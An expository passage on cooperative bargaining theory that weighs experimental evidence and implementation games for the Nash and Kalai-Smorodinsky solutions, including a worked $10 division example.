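Little laboratory evidence separates the two solutions. In *Bargaining with random implementation*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2012) tested a game with a fixed probability that one player receives their demand and the other gets the remainder. The possible agreements favoured one player, and disagreement paid nothing. When the probability was close to 1, players made extreme demands and seldom agreed. Raising the probability also gave the favoured player a larger part of the payoffs. These results mostly support the direction of the theory's predictions, but they do not show that people settle on equal shares.

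Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, let people bargain without a fixed procedure and checked their agreements against the axioms. The data supported Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, but not scale invariance. A significant fraction of agreements split the money equally even when one player would have done better by disagreeing.

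This counts against both solutions, since both are scale invariant and neither leaves a player worse off than disagreement would. It is more consistent with the equal-gain rule, which satisfies independence and monotonicity but depends on the units of utility.

Equal division also makes it hard to compare the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions directly. Suppose two people divide $10 and one of them can receive at most $6. If both value money in proportion to its amount, Nash's solution gives them $5 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives $3.75 to the person with the limit and $6.25 to the other. A $5 split would count against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but it would not show that people maximize the product of their gains, because they might prefer equal amounts.

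### What the games add to the maxmin reading

A game that leads to a chosen solution is easy to invent. Serrano describes one that works for any solution, in which the players get the recommended agreement if they all accept it and something bad otherwise. A game is informative only if its rules resemble a plausible negotiation. Moulin's rules give a player who rejects an offer a chance to take everything. Someone who doubts that Alice has any claim to 30 can also doubt that real negotiations would give her that chance.

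The games give a reason to measure gains in shares. Their rules involve only agreements, probabilities and disagreement, and each player considers only their own preferences, so changing the units of utility cannot change how anyone plays. By contrast, as Serrano notes, a game designed to produce the equal-gain rule would need different rules when the units change.

These procedures give less support to the moral idea of protecting the worst-off player. In Tatur's model, the smallest share matters because a norm fails as soon as one player wants to break it, and the player with the smallest share is the most tempted to gamble on getting everything. Nash's solution also minimizes the greater of the two players' temptations when the temptation is to take slightly more. Both solutions therefore guard against the worst case, but they differ in which gamble the players find tempting.

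The games also don't determine which procedure Alice and George should adopt. Alice does better under Nash's solution and George under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If they had to agree on the rules first, Alice would want alternating offers and George would want Moulin's game, so they would have another bargaining problem.
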